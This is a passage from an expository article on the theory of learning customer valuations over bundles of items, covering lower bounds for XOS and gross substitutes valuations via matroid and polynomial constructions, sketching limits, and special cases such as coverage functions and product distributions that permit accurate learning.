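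The polynomial families also remove the logarithm from the lower bound for XOS valuations. Suppose a learner uses at most n^k samples for some fixed k. When n is large, polynomials of degree at most 2k + 2, with a prime p of at least √n/2, define far more than n^k bundles, and any two of these bundles share fewer than 2k + 3 items, a bound that does not grow with n. The best possible factor is therefore at least a constant times √n, where the constant depends on k. Since the algorithm achieves √n up to a constant, the best possible factor for XOS valuations is exactly of order √n.

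Badanidiyuru and colleagues designed these families to prove a limit on sketches. Two customers with different lists of favourites value at least one bundle in the family differently, by a factor of at least 24 when d = 4. A description accurate to within a smaller factor can't fit both customers, so every possible list needs its own description. Each of 8.6 billion bundles may or may not be on the list, so the description of some customers must be at least 8.6 billion bits long, about a gigabyte. The square-root formula, which stores one number for each of the 10,000 items, describes any of these customers to within a factor of 100.

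## Do diminishing returns or gross substitutes make valuations easier to learn?

In the worst case, assuming diminishing returns or gross substitutes can improve the approximation factor by at most about n^(1/6). Balcan and Harvey proved that no algorithm with polynomially many samples can PMAC-learn submodular valuations to within a factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/3)/log n. For XOS valuations the best factor is of order √n, so diminishing returns might lower the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, but no further. The hard valuations in the proof are matroid rank functions, which are also gross substitutes, so the limit applies to that class too. It holds even if the learner knows the distribution and can ask for the value of any bundle.

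Balcan and colleagues call the result for gross substitutes "quite surprising", because economists usually find these valuations easy to work with. Gross substitutes valuations guarantee that market-clearing prices exist and let an auction that gradually raises item prices find an efficient allocation. Gul and Stacchetti, and separately Milgrom, showed that for any valuation outside the class, one can add other buyers with very simple valuations so that no item prices clear the market.

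Choosing what to buy is also easy with a gross substitutes valuation. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* (Dobzinski, Feige and colleagues, 2021) describes a greedy procedure in which the agent keeps adding the item that raises her surplus the most, and stops when no item would raise it. A valuation is gross substitutes if and only if this procedure finds a best bundle whatever the prices. The procedure fails for the earlier buyer with a budget limit of 4 who values three items at 2, 2 and 4. At prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, it takes the third item, for a surplus of 2.5, and stops. The first two items together would have given a surplus of 3.

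With 50 items, the greedy procedure looks up at most 1,275 of the 1.1 quadrillion values. This makes choosing a bundle easy, but it doesn't help a learner who has to predict the other values. Two valuations can be equally easy to optimise and still differ on an enormous number of bundles.

### Low values instead of high ones

The hard XOS customer in the previous section had a long list of favourite bundles, and valued any bundle at the size of its largest overlap with a favourite. She doesn't have diminishing returns. Suppose she holds two items from one favourite and starts adding items from another that shares no items with the first. The first two items she adds don't change her value, but the third adds 1 to it.

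Balcan and Harvey therefore reverse the construction. Their customer values most bundles of a certain size at the number of items they contain, but values a selected list of "capped" bundles at much less. For example, a film fan might value each film at 1 but lose interest after 20 films of the same kind. An item from a capped bundle adds 1 until the customer reaches the cap and nothing afterwards, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

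To defeat a learner, the construction needs a large family of bundles, each with s items. For every choice of which bundles to cap, there must be a matroid that gives the capped bundles a low rank b and the others the full rank s. The learner can then tell which of the sampled bundles are capped, but gets no information about the rest.

Calling a set independent if it contains at most b items from each capped bundle doesn't always produce a matroid. Balcan and Harvey give an example with five items, where {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} each have a cap of 2 and independent sets can have at most four items. Both {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4} are independent. In a matroid, the smaller set could gain an item from the larger one and stay independent. But adding item 1 to {2, 3, 4} would break the first cap, and adding item 5 would break the second.

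The resulting valuation doesn't have diminishing returns either. The largest independent set inside {2, 3, 4} has three items, and adding item 1 leaves the value at 3. The largest one inside {2, 3, 4, 5} also has three items, but adding item 1 raises the value to 4 because {1, 2, 4, 5} is independent.

The problem is that item 3 counts towards both caps, so {2, 3, 4} reaches both with only three items. Subtracting the size of the overlap fixes this by allowing at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 items from the two bundles together. This excludes {1, 2, 4, 5}, and every maximal independent set now has three items.

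### The rule for many bundles

For larger numbers of capped bundles A₁, A₂, …, there is one rule for each collection J of them. Write A(J) for the set of all items that appear in at least one bundle in J. An independent set I must satisfy

|I ∩ A(J)| ≤ g(J), where g(J) = Σ b_j − ( Σ |A_j| − |A(J)| ).

Both sums run over the bundles in J. The expression in brackets measures the total overlap, and it is zero if the bundles are disjoint.

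These rules define a matroid whenever at least one set satisfies them all. To see why, define the slack of a collection J as the number of items that I could still gain from A(J) under its rule:

g(J) − |I ∩ A(J)| = |A(J) \ I| − Σ ( |A_j| − b_j ).

The first term on the right counts the items outside I that the bundles in J cover. This is a coverage function of J, so it has diminishing returns. The second term is additive, so the slack as a whole has diminishing returns. If J₁ and J₂ both have zero slack, it follows that

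slack(J₁ ∪ J₂) + slack(J₁ ∩ J₂) ≤ slack(J₁) + slack(J₂) = 0.

Slack is never negative for an independent set, so J₁ ∪ J₂ also has zero slack. Merging all the zero-slack collections gives a single largest one, J*.

Now let I′ be a larger independent set. It contains at most g(J*) items from A(J*), while I contains exactly that many. I′ must therefore have more items than I outside A(J*), and at least one of them is not in I. Adding this item to I breaks no rule, because every rule that involves it still has slack. The independent sets therefore satisfy the exchange property required for a matroid.

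### More bundles than items

These rules can handle at most n capped bundles. Each cap is smaller than its bundle, so each bundle subtracts at least 1 in the formula

g(J) = |A(J)| − Σ ( |A_j| − b_j ) ≤ n − |J|.

With more than n capped bundles, g becomes negative for the collection of all of them, so even the empty set breaks the rule. There can therefore be at most n capped bundles, which is too few to prevent learning, because a learner could easily collect more than n samples.

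Balcan and Harvey solve this by discarding the rules for collections of t or more bundles and instead limiting every independent set to s items. The remaining rules still define a matroid if g(J) is at least 0 for collections of fewer than t bundles and at least s for collections of t to 2t − 2 bundles. This works because two zero-slack collections with fewer than t bundles each merge into one with at most 2t − 2. If the merged collection has fewer than t bundles, the earlier argument applies. Otherwise, the set I contains at least s items, so no larger independent set exists.

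The remaining task is to find many bundles with so little overlap that g(J) stays large. This is the job of an expander graph, which here links each bundle to its items in such a way that any small collection of bundles reaches almost as many items as it would without overlaps. Random choice produces such graphs. With logarithms to base 2, Balcan and Harvey use k bundles of s = n^(1/3) items, a cap of b = 8 log k, and t = s/(4 log k). Any j of the bundles, for j up to 2t, then lose at most bj/4 items to overlaps, so

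g(J) ≥ bj − bj/4 = 3bj/4.

When j reaches t, this is at least 1.5s, more than the s that the truncated rules require. An uncapped bundle shares at most b(j + 1)/4 items with any j capped ones. This is never more than bj/2, so the uncapped bundle satisfies every rule and has full rank.

The exponent 1/3 comes from the overlaps between bundles. If bundles are random, j of them contain js items in total, counting repeats, and each new item repeats an earlier one with probability at most js/n. The construction works only if repeats make up at most a share b/(4s) of the items, and this must hold for collections of up to 2t = 4s/b bundles. So 4s²/(bn) must be smaller than b/(4s), or equivalently, 16s³ must be smaller than b²n. The cap b only needs to be logarithmic in k, so s can't be much larger than n^(1/3).

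### How large the market must be

The theorem states that for any k ≥ 8 with log k much smaller than n^(1/3), there is a family of k bundles of n^(1/3) items each. Whichever of these bundles are chosen to be capped, some matroid gives those bundles rank 8 log k and the others rank n^(1/3).

With k = 8, the smallest number of bundles allowed, the cap is 24, so the two ranks differ only if n is more than 24³ = 13,824. But a learner would soon see all eight bundles. If there are as many bundles as items, n^(1/3) exceeds the cap of 8 log n only above about 5.8 million items, and reaches ten times the cap only at about 21 billion. Balcan and Harvey also mention k = n^(log n), which eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. With that many bundles, n^(1/3) exceeds the cap only above about 2.5 trillion items.

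The truncated rules can do much better in a market of ordinary size if the bundles come from polynomials instead of an expander. The previous section described a family by Badanidiyuru and colleagues that has 912,673 bundles of 97 items, from a market of 10,000 items, with at most 2 items in common between any two bundles. Any j of these bundles lose at most j(j − 1) items to overlaps. With a cap of 20, this gives

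g(J) ≥ 20j − j(j − 1) = j(21 − j).

With t = 7, g(J) is at least 98 for j from 7 to 12, above the required 97. For smaller j it is at least 20, so a capped bundle has rank exactly 20. An uncapped bundle shares at most 2j items with j capped ones, which is within the limit for every j up to 6, so its rank is 97. Suppose each bundle is capped or left uncapped by a fair coin flip. For a bundle outside the sample, a prediction can be good whether or not the bundle is capped only if α is at least 97/20 = 4.85.

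The same calculation works for the larger polynomial families, and the table compares the results with the previous section's limits for XOS valuations. As before, the limits apply to learners whose samples cover only a small part of the family.

| Number of bundles | Largest overlap | Cap | Smallest possible α, gross substitutes | Smallest possible α, XOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 912,673 | 2 | 20 | 4.85 | 48.5 |
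| 88.5 million | 3 | 24 | 4.04 | 32.3 |
| 8.6 billion | 4 | 28 | 3.46 | 24.3 |

At this size, the square-root algorithm from the previous section guarantees a factor of about 100 from 180 million samples. No algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3.46 with that many, even for gross substitutes valuations. The best achievable factor for gross substitutes could be anywhere between these numbers, so a gross substitutes customer might be far easier to learn than an XOS customer in practice. The polynomial version's limit grows on the order of n^(1/4), so the expander version's limit eventually exceeds it as n grows.

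### Why asking for values does not help

Balcan and Harvey need only 8n^c bundles to defeat a learner with n^c samples. The cap is then 8(c log n + 3), which gives the limit of order n^(1/3)/log n. They show that with probability at least 1/8, the learner's predictions are bad on at least a quarter of new bundles.

A learner that can choose its questions can ask about the union of many bundles, and the answer could depend on many coin flips at once. Each answer is still a whole number from 0 to n, so q questions have at most (n + 1)^q possible sequences of answers. A learner that uses no randomness must therefore end up with one of at most (n + 1)^q prediction functions, even if it knows the family and the distribution.

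If α is smaller than the ratio of the two ranks, each of these functions can give a good prediction for a bundle if the bundle is capped or if it is uncapped, but not both. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given function's predictions are good on more than 51% of the k bundles is at most e^(−0.0002k). If k is at least 10,000·q·ln(n + 1), this is at most (n + 1)^(−2q). By the union bound, the probability that any of the possible functions does so well is at most (n + 1)^(−q). The learner's predictions are therefore almost certain to be bad on at least 49% of the family. Yao's minimax principle extends the result to learners that use randomness.

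No real customer could remember millions of independent coin flips, so Balcan and Harvey replace them with a pseudorandom function, a short rule whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Such rules exist if one-way functions do, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The customer can then quickly work out the value of any bundle in the family, but no polynomial-time learner can achieve a factor of n^(1/3 − c) for any constant c > 0. This only partly solves the problem, because it is still unknown whether she could quickly work out the value of every other bundle too.

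This version shows that a short description of the customer's tastes is not enough to make fast learning possible. The limit is on computing time, since a learner with unlimited time could search through all the short rules. A customer whose tastes follow a cryptographic rule is hardly more realistic than one whose tastes are set by coin flips.

### Why the limit applies to gross substitutes

Balcan and colleagues carry the limit over to gross substitutes valuations by showing that every matroid rank function passes the three-item test. Suppose the agent already holds some bundle, and let r(S) be the number that S would add to its rank. This r is also a matroid rank function. For any three items a, b and c, the test requires the largest of these sums to occur at least twice:

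- r({a, b}) + r(c)
- r({a, c}) + r(b)
- r({b, c}) + r(a)

It is enough to show that the first sum is never larger than both of the others, because the same argument works for each of the three.

If r({a, b}) is 0 or 1, the pair adds no more than its better item, say a. The first sum is then r(a) + r(c), which is at most the third sum, r(a) + r({b, c}).

If r({a, b}) is 2, then a and b each add 1. Suppose that c forms a pair worth 2 with one of them, say a. The second sum is then 2 + 1 = 3, which is the largest possible. Otherwise {a, c} and {b, c} are each worth 1. By submodularity,

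r({a, b, c}) + r(c) ≤ r({a, c}) + r({b, c}) = 2.

Since r({a, b, c}) is at least 2, r(c) must be 0, and all three sums are 2.

The limit also covers some narrower classes, such as the "order-neutral" submodular valuations studied in *Rank Functions of Flag Matroids with Applications to Order-Neutral Submodular Valuations* (Vaduthala, 2026). With these valuations, adding the same items in a different order changes only the order of the gains. Vaduthala proves that all order-neutral valuations are gross substitutes. Matroid rank functions are order-neutral, because adding the items of a rank-5 bundle in any order produces five gains of 1 and zeros for the rest. So order-neutral valuations are just as hard to learn in the worst case.

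The limit does not apply to OXS valuations, the narrowest class in the chain. According to Balcan and Harvey, later work by Badanidiyuru and colleagues implies that a learner with unlimited computing time can predict these valuations to within any constant factor above 1.

### No compact bidding language

A bidding language is a format in which bidders report their valuations to an auctioneer. Several economists and computer scientists had asked whether bidders with gross substitutes valuations could always report them briefly. Balcan and Harvey's matroids show that they can't, even if the auctioneer accepts an approximation within any factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/3)/log n.

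The proof is the same counting argument as for XOS sketches. With k bundles in the family, there are 2^k ways to choose the capped ones. Each choice needs its own description, so some valuations need at least k bits. Since k can grow faster than any polynomial, descriptions of polynomial length are not enough.

With the largest polynomial family in the table, some gross substitutes bidders would need more than a gigabyte to describe their valuations to within a factor of 3.4. Existing bidding languages can give much shorter descriptions, but only because they either cannot express these valuations or express them inaccurately.

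Approximating these valuations with a simpler class doesn't help either. *On the Approximation of Submodular Functions* (2013) uses the same matroids to show that sums of coverage functions can't approximate every submodular valuation within a factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/3)/log² n. Coverage functions have short approximate descriptions, so there are too few of them to match all the matroids.

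### The gap between n^(1/3) and √n

The square-root algorithm learns submodular valuations to within a factor of √(n + 1), so the best possible factor is between about n^(1/3), the current lower bound, and √n. For a million items, this range is 100 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Balcan and Harvey suspect that the lower bound can be raised to about √n, and expect such a proof to involve "very interesting" matroids or submodular functions.

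This would probably take a new construction. In the current one, bundles much larger than n^(1/3) overlap so much that the rules no longer leave enough room. Goemans and colleagues proved a limit of about √n for learners that must approximate a submodular valuation on every bundle. But their proof works by hiding one unusual region that the learner's questions are unlikely to find, and a PMAC learner can still succeed if it is wrong there.

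No later work seems to have narrowed the gap. *Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions* (2014) reports the same two exponents for sketches of submodular valuations. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes, 2013) improves both bounds for valuations with low curvature, where every item keeps much of its value no matter how many others the agent holds. At full curvature, where an item can become worthless, the bounds are again n^(1/3) and √n.

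Dobzinski and colleagues remark that coverage functions can't approximate gross substitutes valuations to within a factor smaller than about √n. But the argument they sketch relies on Balcan and Harvey's matroids having no short descriptions, which supports only a limit of about n^(1/3).

### How far submodular valuations are from gross substitutes

If every submodular valuation were within a constant factor of some gross substitutes valuation, any sketch for gross substitutes would also work for submodular valuations, with only a constant-factor loss. The three-item test suggests that this might be true, since Dobzinski and colleagues show that for every submodular valuation, the second-largest of the three sums is at least 3/4 of the largest. The buyer with the budget limit of 4 meets this bound exactly, with sums of 6, 6 and 8.

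However, small local violations can add up. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that some submodular valuations are at least a factor of order log n/log log n away from every gross substitutes valuation. Their proof uses interchangeable items, meaning that swapping one for the other never changes a bundle's value. In a gross substitutes valuation, an item can't add more value to its interchangeable partner alone than to any third item alone. The budget-limited buyer violates this condition, because the first item adds 2 to the second, its partner, but nothing to the third. The proof extends the condition to groups of items and applies it to larger examples of budget-limited buyers.

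For budget-limited buyers in general, this factor has the right order of growth. For all submodular valuations, the exact factor is unknown. The best general upper bound is about √n, and it applies to every subadditive valuation. This bound comes from the formula √c(S) in the previous section, where c is additive. Dobzinski and colleagues show that any such concave function of an additive valuation is within a logarithmic factor of a gross substitutes valuation. A learner that assumes gross substitutes can therefore approximate any subadditive customer's valuation within a factor of √n, up to logarithmic factors, if it can find the right gross substitutes valuation.

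## Which further assumptions make accurate learning possible?

The hard-to-learn customers in the last two sections have more favourite or capped bundles than any sample of polynomial size could cover, and the hard distributions draw only those bundles. The limits of √n for XOS and about n^(1/3) for gross substitutes may therefore not apply to customers with simpler tastes or to records of more ordinary bundles. Černý and colleagues report that researchers responded to the impossibility results by looking for narrower classes that are easier to learn.

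A shop often can't check whether a customer satisfies an assumption, but it can check the predictions that follow from it. Suppose the shop withholds 100 recorded bundles from the learner, and the predictions are within the promised factor on all of them. If the predictions were outside that factor on more than 4.5% of bundles, all 100 would be within it less than 1% of the time. The check requires only that future bundles come from the same distribution as the records.

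### XOS valuations with few clauses

An XOS customer's valuation may have only R clauses, for example because she is choosing between R holiday destinations. Balcan and colleagues prove that a learner can then predict her values to within a factor of about R^η in time n^(O(1/η)), for any η > 0.

The maximum over the clauses is hard to fit directly, so the proof replaces it with an average. Let k_j(S) be the value that clause j gives to bundle S, choose a whole number L, and define

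A(S) = ( k₁(S)^L + … + k_R(S)^L ) / R.

The largest of R non-negative numbers is at least their average and at most their sum, so

A(S) ≤ v(S)^L ≤ R·A(S).

With η = 1/L, the L-th root of A(S) is therefore within a factor of R^η of the true value. Higher powers make this estimate more accurate because they magnify the differences between clauses, until the largest clause accounts for most of the average.

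The earlier traveller values swimming at 5 and dining at 2 on the coast, and skiing at 6 and dining at 3 in the mountains. With L = 2, all three activities together give A = (7² + 9²)/2 = 65. The square root is about 8.1, and the true value is 9. Skiing alone gives A = (0 + 36)/2 = 18, with a square root of about 4.2, while the true value is 6. Here the square root is too low by a factor of √2, the largest error the bound allows.

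The learner doesn't know the clauses, but it does know what form A must take. Let s, d and k be 1 if the bundle includes swimming, dining and skiing respectively, and 0 otherwise. Since s² = s, and likewise for d and k,

( (5s + 2d)² + (6k + 3d)² ) / 2 = 12.5s + 6.5d + 18k + 10sd + 18kd.

This is linear if each pair of activities counts as an extra item that is present when both activities are. The separating-plane algorithm for XOS valuations therefore works here too, with v(S)^L as the height and R in place of n. It needs one weight for each set of up to L items, and the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The trade-off for a customer with 16 clauses over 100 items is as follows.

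| L | Approximation factor | Weights to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 166,750 |
| 4 | 2 | 4,087,975 |

With 100 weights, the general algorithm guarantees a factor of 10, so L = 1 is worse than making no assumption, but L = 2 is much better. A factor of 2 requires L = log₂ R, which makes the running time polynomial if R is fixed, but not if R grows with n.

The fast algorithm also needs far more data than the problem requires. If each weight in the 16 clauses is a whole number of dollars up to 1,023, then 16,000 bits describe the customer completely. By the counting argument from the first section, a learner with unlimited computing time could predict 95% of bundles exactly, with 99% confidence, from about 222,000 samples.

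The assumption suits a customer with a few mutually exclusive plans for the goods. If no plane fits the records, her valuation must have more than R clauses, so data can refute the assumption. If a plane fits a large enough sample, its predictions are good on most bundles whether or not the assumption is true.

However, a customer's valuation can have a huge number of clauses even when her tastes are simple. Suppose she wants any 5 of 100 equally good items and has no use for a sixth. Each set of 5 items needs its own clause, with weight 1 on those items and 0 on the rest, so her valuation has more than 75 million clauses.

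### Clauses with few items

The clauses of the customer who wants any 5 items all contain few items. Balcan and colleagues show that if no clause has more than R items, a learner can achieve a factor only slightly above R, however many clauses there are. The learner scores each item by the lowest value of any sampled bundle that contains it, and items that never appeared in the sample score zero. It then predicts that a new bundle's value is the highest score among its items.

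For example, a traveller can visit one of three towns with two attractions each. The first has a museum worth 6 and a castle worth 4, the second a beach worth 5 and a boat trip worth 3, and the third a zoo worth 7 and a garden worth 1. The learner sees five bundles of vouchers:

| Sampled bundle | True value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| museum, castle | 10 | 6 |
| museum, beach | 6 | 6 |
| castle, beach, garden | 5 | 5 |
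| boat trip, garden | 3 | 3 |
| beach, boat trip, zoo | 8 | 8 |

The museum appears in bundles worth 10 and 6, so it scores 6. The castle and the beach each score 5, the boat trip and the garden each score 3, and the zoo scores 8.

On the sampled bundles, a prediction is never too high, because each item's score is at most the value of any sampled bundle that contains it. The prediction is also at most a factor of R too low. A bundle is worth at least as much as any item in it, so an item's score is at least the item's own value. The clause that gives a bundle its value has at most R items, so the bundle is worth at most R times its best item.

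A new bundle can break the first of these limits. The beach and boat trip together are predicted to be worth 5 and are worth 8, which is within the factor of 2, but the castle and garden together are also predicted to be worth 5 and are worth only 4. More samples would fix this by lowering the scores of items that appear in low-value bundles. With 1,000 items, values between $1 and $1 million, and scores rounded to steps of 10%, there are about 145 possible scores per item. The counting argument then requires about 100,000 samples for good predictions on 95% of bundles.

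The factor R has the right order of growth as long as R is at most about √n. The polynomial families from the section on XOS valuations arrange the items in a grid, and each bundle takes one item from every column. If we keep only R columns, each bundle has R items, and any two of them still share at most d items. A learner whose samples cover little of such a family can't do better than a factor of R/d.

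If a customer's clauses are short, at most R items count towards the value of a bundle, however large it is. One record can be enough to rule out short clauses. For example, if another record had listed a value of 13 for the museum, castle and boat trip together, that would be more than twice the highest score for any of the three, which is 6, so at least one clause would need three or more items.

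### OXS valuations with few parts, or few items per part

An OXS customer divides a bundle among several unit-demand valuations, which we call parts. The earlier traveller who needs a plane ticket, a hotel room and a rental car has three parts, even if she chooses among hundreds of hotels. At most one item counts in each part, so an OXS valuation with R parts is also an XOS valuation with at most R items per clause. The scoring rule therefore predicts this traveller's values to within a factor slightly above 3.

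Balcan and colleagues show that if R is fixed, a learner can also predict the values of most bundles exactly. The customer values a bundle as much as the best combination of R items in it. She therefore has a unit-demand valuation over combinations, and the scoring rule learns such valuations exactly on most bundles. But the number of samples grows as n^R·log(n/δ)/ε. With 100 items and R = 3, exact predictions on 95% of bundles require about 180 million samples, ignoring the constant.

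The reverse case has many parts with few items in each. Balcan and colleagues describe an aircraft manufacturer that buys more than a million components, each available from a few suppliers. If each part has at most R items, the sum of the items' individual values is at least the true value of the set and at most R times that value. This is because, when each item is assigned to the part where it is worth the most, the best item in a part is worth at least 1/R of that part's total. For example, three engines worth 10, 9 and 8 add up to 27, which is 2.7 times the value of the best one. A linear function is therefore accurate to within a factor of R, and the separating-plane algorithm finds one with about as many samples as in the general case, without squaring the values.

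The example is a little odd, because an aircraft without engines is worth very little to its manufacturer. The assumption better fits a dealer who resells components, since the dealer can earn a separate profit on each type.

### Coverage functions

Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that polynomially many samples are enough to learn coverage functions to within any constant factor above 1, whatever the distribution.

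The items may cover an enormous number of weighted points, so the proof approximates the valuation with a random sample of them. It draws points with probability proportional to their importance, defined as the largest share a point makes up of any single item's value. Sampling by weight alone might leave out every point from an item that is worth very little. The importances add up to at most n. To approximate the valuation within a factor of 1 + ε, the proof draws 27n²/ε² points and adjusts their weights so that every bundle's expected value stays the same.

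After this adjustment, each draw contributes at most a fraction ε²/(27n) of the value of any bundle that covers the drawn point. Because the draws are independent and their contributions are this small, a Chernoff bound shows that the estimate for a given bundle has a relative error above ε/3 with probability at most 2e^(−n). Across all 2^n bundles, the probability that any estimate has an error that large is at most 2·(2/e)^n, which is below 1 if there are at least three items. So some sample of points estimates every bundle to within this error, and that sample is a sketch of the valuation. The counting argument then turns the sketch into a learning result.

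These numbers are polynomial but large. With 50 items and ε = 0.1, the sketch has 6.75 million points, and recording which items cover each point takes about 340 million bits. The counting argument then gives an upper bound of more than four billion samples to get 95% of bundles right to within 10%, though fewer might be enough.

The result also does not account for computing time. *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals* (Feldman and Kothari, 2013) shows that a fast algorithm for learning coverage functions under every distribution would also learn disjoint DNF formulas, which are lists of logical conditions where at most one can be true at a time. The best known algorithm for that problem takes time exponential in roughly n^(1/3). *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) cites the learning result for coverage functions, but proves that samples are still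 not enough to find a nearly best bundle of limited size.

Every valuation can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of terms, where each term is 1 if the bundle contains at least one item from a particular set, and 0 otherwise. Feldman and Kothari point out that coverage functions are the valuations for which no weight is negative, so every other submodular valuation has at least one negative weight. In a coverage function, each term corresponds to a point that the items in its set cover.

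In the earlier example of three cables, one cable is worth 1, and two or three are worth 2. The weights are 1 for each pair of cables and −1 for the set of all three. A single cable belongs to two of the pairs and to the full set, so its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For two or three cables, the total is 3 − 1 = 2. Negative weights undermine the sampling proof because a bundle's value can be a small difference between two large totals, and a small relative error in either total can exceed the value itself. The hard matroids have no sketches, so no sampling method could work for them.

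The assumption makes sense for a buyer who cares only about reach, such as an advertiser who wants as many people as possible to see an advertisement at least once. An advertiser who wants people to see it three times doesn't have a coverage function. For any three items a, b and c, the weight of the points that all three cover is

v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v({a, b}) − v({a, c}) − v({b, c}) + v({a, b, c}),

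so a negative result refutes the assumption. The cables give 3 − 6 + 2 = −1. A survey could ask for these seven values, but random records are unlikely to include all of them.

### Bundles with independent items

The results so far mostly restrict the customer's valuation and allow any distribution over bundles. Balcan and Harvey also study product distributions, in which each item enters a bundle independently with its own fixed probability. They assume that the valuation is submodular, that no item adds more than 1 to a bundle's value, and that the smallest non-zero value is 1. Matroid rank functions satisfy all three conditions, so this setting includes the hard matroids from the previous section.

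Under these assumptions, almost all bundles are worth nearly the same amount. For any b and t ≥ 0,

Pr[ v(S) ≤ b − t√b ] · Pr[ v(S) ≥ b ] ≤ e^(−t²/4).

Suppose the median bundle is worth 2,500. Setting t = 6 and applying the inequality on both sides of the median shows that at least 99.95% of bundles are worth between 2,200 and 2,820. This range doesn't depend on the number of items for sale. Without diminishing returns, the standard bound allows fluctuations of about √n for n items, which is 1,000 for a million items.

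Diminishing returns help by limiting how much a bundle's value fluctuates. If we add the items of a bundle S one at a time, their gains in value total v(S). Removing some of the items lowers the value by at most the sum of their gains, because each removed item adds no more to a larger bundle than it did when we first added it. No gain exceeds 1, so the squares of the gains also add up to at most v(S). An inequality by Talagrand then limits the fluctuations to about the square root of v(S).

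If the average value μ of the sampled bundles is large enough, the learning rule predicts μ/4 for every bundle. Almost all values lie between μ/4 and 2μ, so this achieves a factor of 8. If the shop already knows that the average is large, 16·log(1/δ) samples are enough, or about 74 for 99% confidence. If μ is small, the rule predicts 0 for any bundle made up entirely of items from worthless sampled bundles and 1 for every other bundle, which achieves a factor of 26,000·log(1/ε).

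These constants are too large to be useful in most shops. To get good predictions on 95% of bundles, the average must be at least about 33,700, which requires at least that many items. In the other case, the factor is about 78,000. Every non-zero value is between 1 and n, so a shop with fewer than 78,000 items could achieve a better factor by predicting 1 for every bundle that isn't worthless. Balcan and Harvey mention that other proofs give better constants, and the example with a median of 2,500 suggests that the rule would work well at much smaller values.

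A more basic problem is that when the average is large, the rule's prediction doesn't depend on which items are in the bundle. Suppose a customer values half of a shop's 200,000 items at 1 each and the rest at nothing, and each item enters a bundle with probability 1/2. The average bundle is worth 50,000 to her, and more than 99% of bundles are within 1% of this. The shop can predict her values accurately without knowing any of the items she likes. The learner meets the PMAC requirement because nearly all random bundles of this kind have about the same value.

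The items in real baskets are not independent, since people who buy a tent often buy pegs too. A shop can test for this dependence by counting how often pairs of items appear together. It can also measure how much the recorded values vary. If the customer has diminishing returns, an item never adds more than it is worth alone, so checking that no item adds more than 1 takes n further values, one for each item alone.

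### When every bundle is equally likely

If each item enters a bundle independently with probability 1/2, every bundle is equally likely. The learner can then do better than predicting the average value, because it can often find a small group of items that matter. In the results below, values are scaled so that none exceeds 1, and ε is the average absolute error.

For coverage functions, Feldman and Kothari keep only the items that add at least ε² to a random bundle on average, and replace the effect of the others with its average. The resulting formula has an average error of at most ε and uses at most 4/ε² items. For an error of 0.1, that is at most 400 items, however many are for sale. The other items may matter a lot in total, but their individual effects are small and mostly average out.

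Any approach of this kind needs a number of items that grows as 1/ε². For example, if 25 equally good items are worth 1 in total, the value of a random bundle has a standard deviation of 0.1. A formula that ignores most of the items can't get its typical error much below 0.1.

Feldman and Vondrák extend this to other classes, including self-bounding functions, in *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (2013). A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. A valuation is self-bounding if the losses from removing each item of a bundle separately never add up to more than the bundle's value. All submodular and XOS valuations have this property, but some subadditive ones don't. In the earlier subadditive example, one item is worth 2, two are worth 3 and three are worth 5. Removing any one of the three items loses 2, so the losses add up to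 6, more than the bundle's value.

| Class | Items that the formula needs |
|---|---|
| Coverage | order of 1/ε² |
| Submodular | Õ(1/ε²) |
| XOS | at least 2^(Ω(1/ε)), at most 2^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Self-bounding | at most 2^(O(1/ε²)) |

The upper bounds for XOS and self-bounding functions also hold for the root mean square error, which is at least as large as the average error.

So diminishing returns make a much bigger difference here than in the worst case. An example shows why XOS valuations can depend on so many items. A customer has 1,024 non-overlapping favourite bundles of 10 items each, and values any bundle at the largest fraction of a single favourite that it contains. A random bundle contains a complete favourite about 63% of the time and is then worth 1. Otherwise it is almost always worth 0.9. Predicting 1 every time therefore gives an average error of about 0.04. To get well below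 that, a formula must depend on most of the 10,240 items, because a single missing item makes a favourite incomplete.

For coverage functions, Feldman and Kothari give an algorithm that finds the formula in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. It uses Fourier analysis, which describes a valuation by one coefficient for each set of items. For a single item, the coefficient's magnitude is half the average value that the item adds to a random bundle. In a coverage function, a set's coefficient is never larger in magnitude than that of any non-empty set inside it. The learner can therefore start with single items and extend only the sets whose coefficients are large.

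The same paper derives a PMAC guarantee from this. A learner can predict a coverage function over n items to within a factor of 1 + γ on all but a share s of bundles, using about log n/(γs)⁴ samples, up to further logarithmic factors. For a factor of 1.1 on 90% of bundles, 1/(γs)⁴ is 100 million, but adding more items barely increases the number of samples needed.

The known algorithm for submodular valuations in general takes time exponential in about 1/(γs)², which is 10,000 in the same case. *Tight Bounds on ℓ₁ Approximation and Learning of Self-Bounding Functions* (Feldman and Kothari, 2014) shows that learning self-bounding functions to an average error of ε takes time n^(Θ̃(1/ε)), if a standard assumption about the difficulty of learning juntas is true. This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks.

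The customer's valuation only has to belong to the right class, but the data have to be very unusual. In a shop with 10,000 items, a typical random bundle contains about 5,000 of them. A formula with a small average error over such bundles may be useless for customers who buy ten items at a time. Such data are more realistic if the seller designs the bundles for an experiment, or if the "items" are the input features of a machine-learning model.

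For coverage functions, Feldman and Kothari partly remove this restriction. They give an algorithm that works for any product distribution, and for any distribution in which all bundles of the same size are equally likely, such as random bundles of exactly ten items. The algorithm doesn't require the customer's valuation to be a coverage function. Its average error is at most ε more than that of the best coverage function for the data, so a small departure from the assumption adds only a little error. It runs in time n^(O(log(1/ε))).

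### Limited complementarity

Every class so far rules out complementarity, at least between separate bundles. A pen and paper are complements because the pen is useful only with paper. Spectrum licences are complements when one is worth more to a buyer who holds the same frequencies in neighbouring states. *Learning Set Functions with Limited Complementarity* (Zhang, 2019) allows a limited amount of complementarity.

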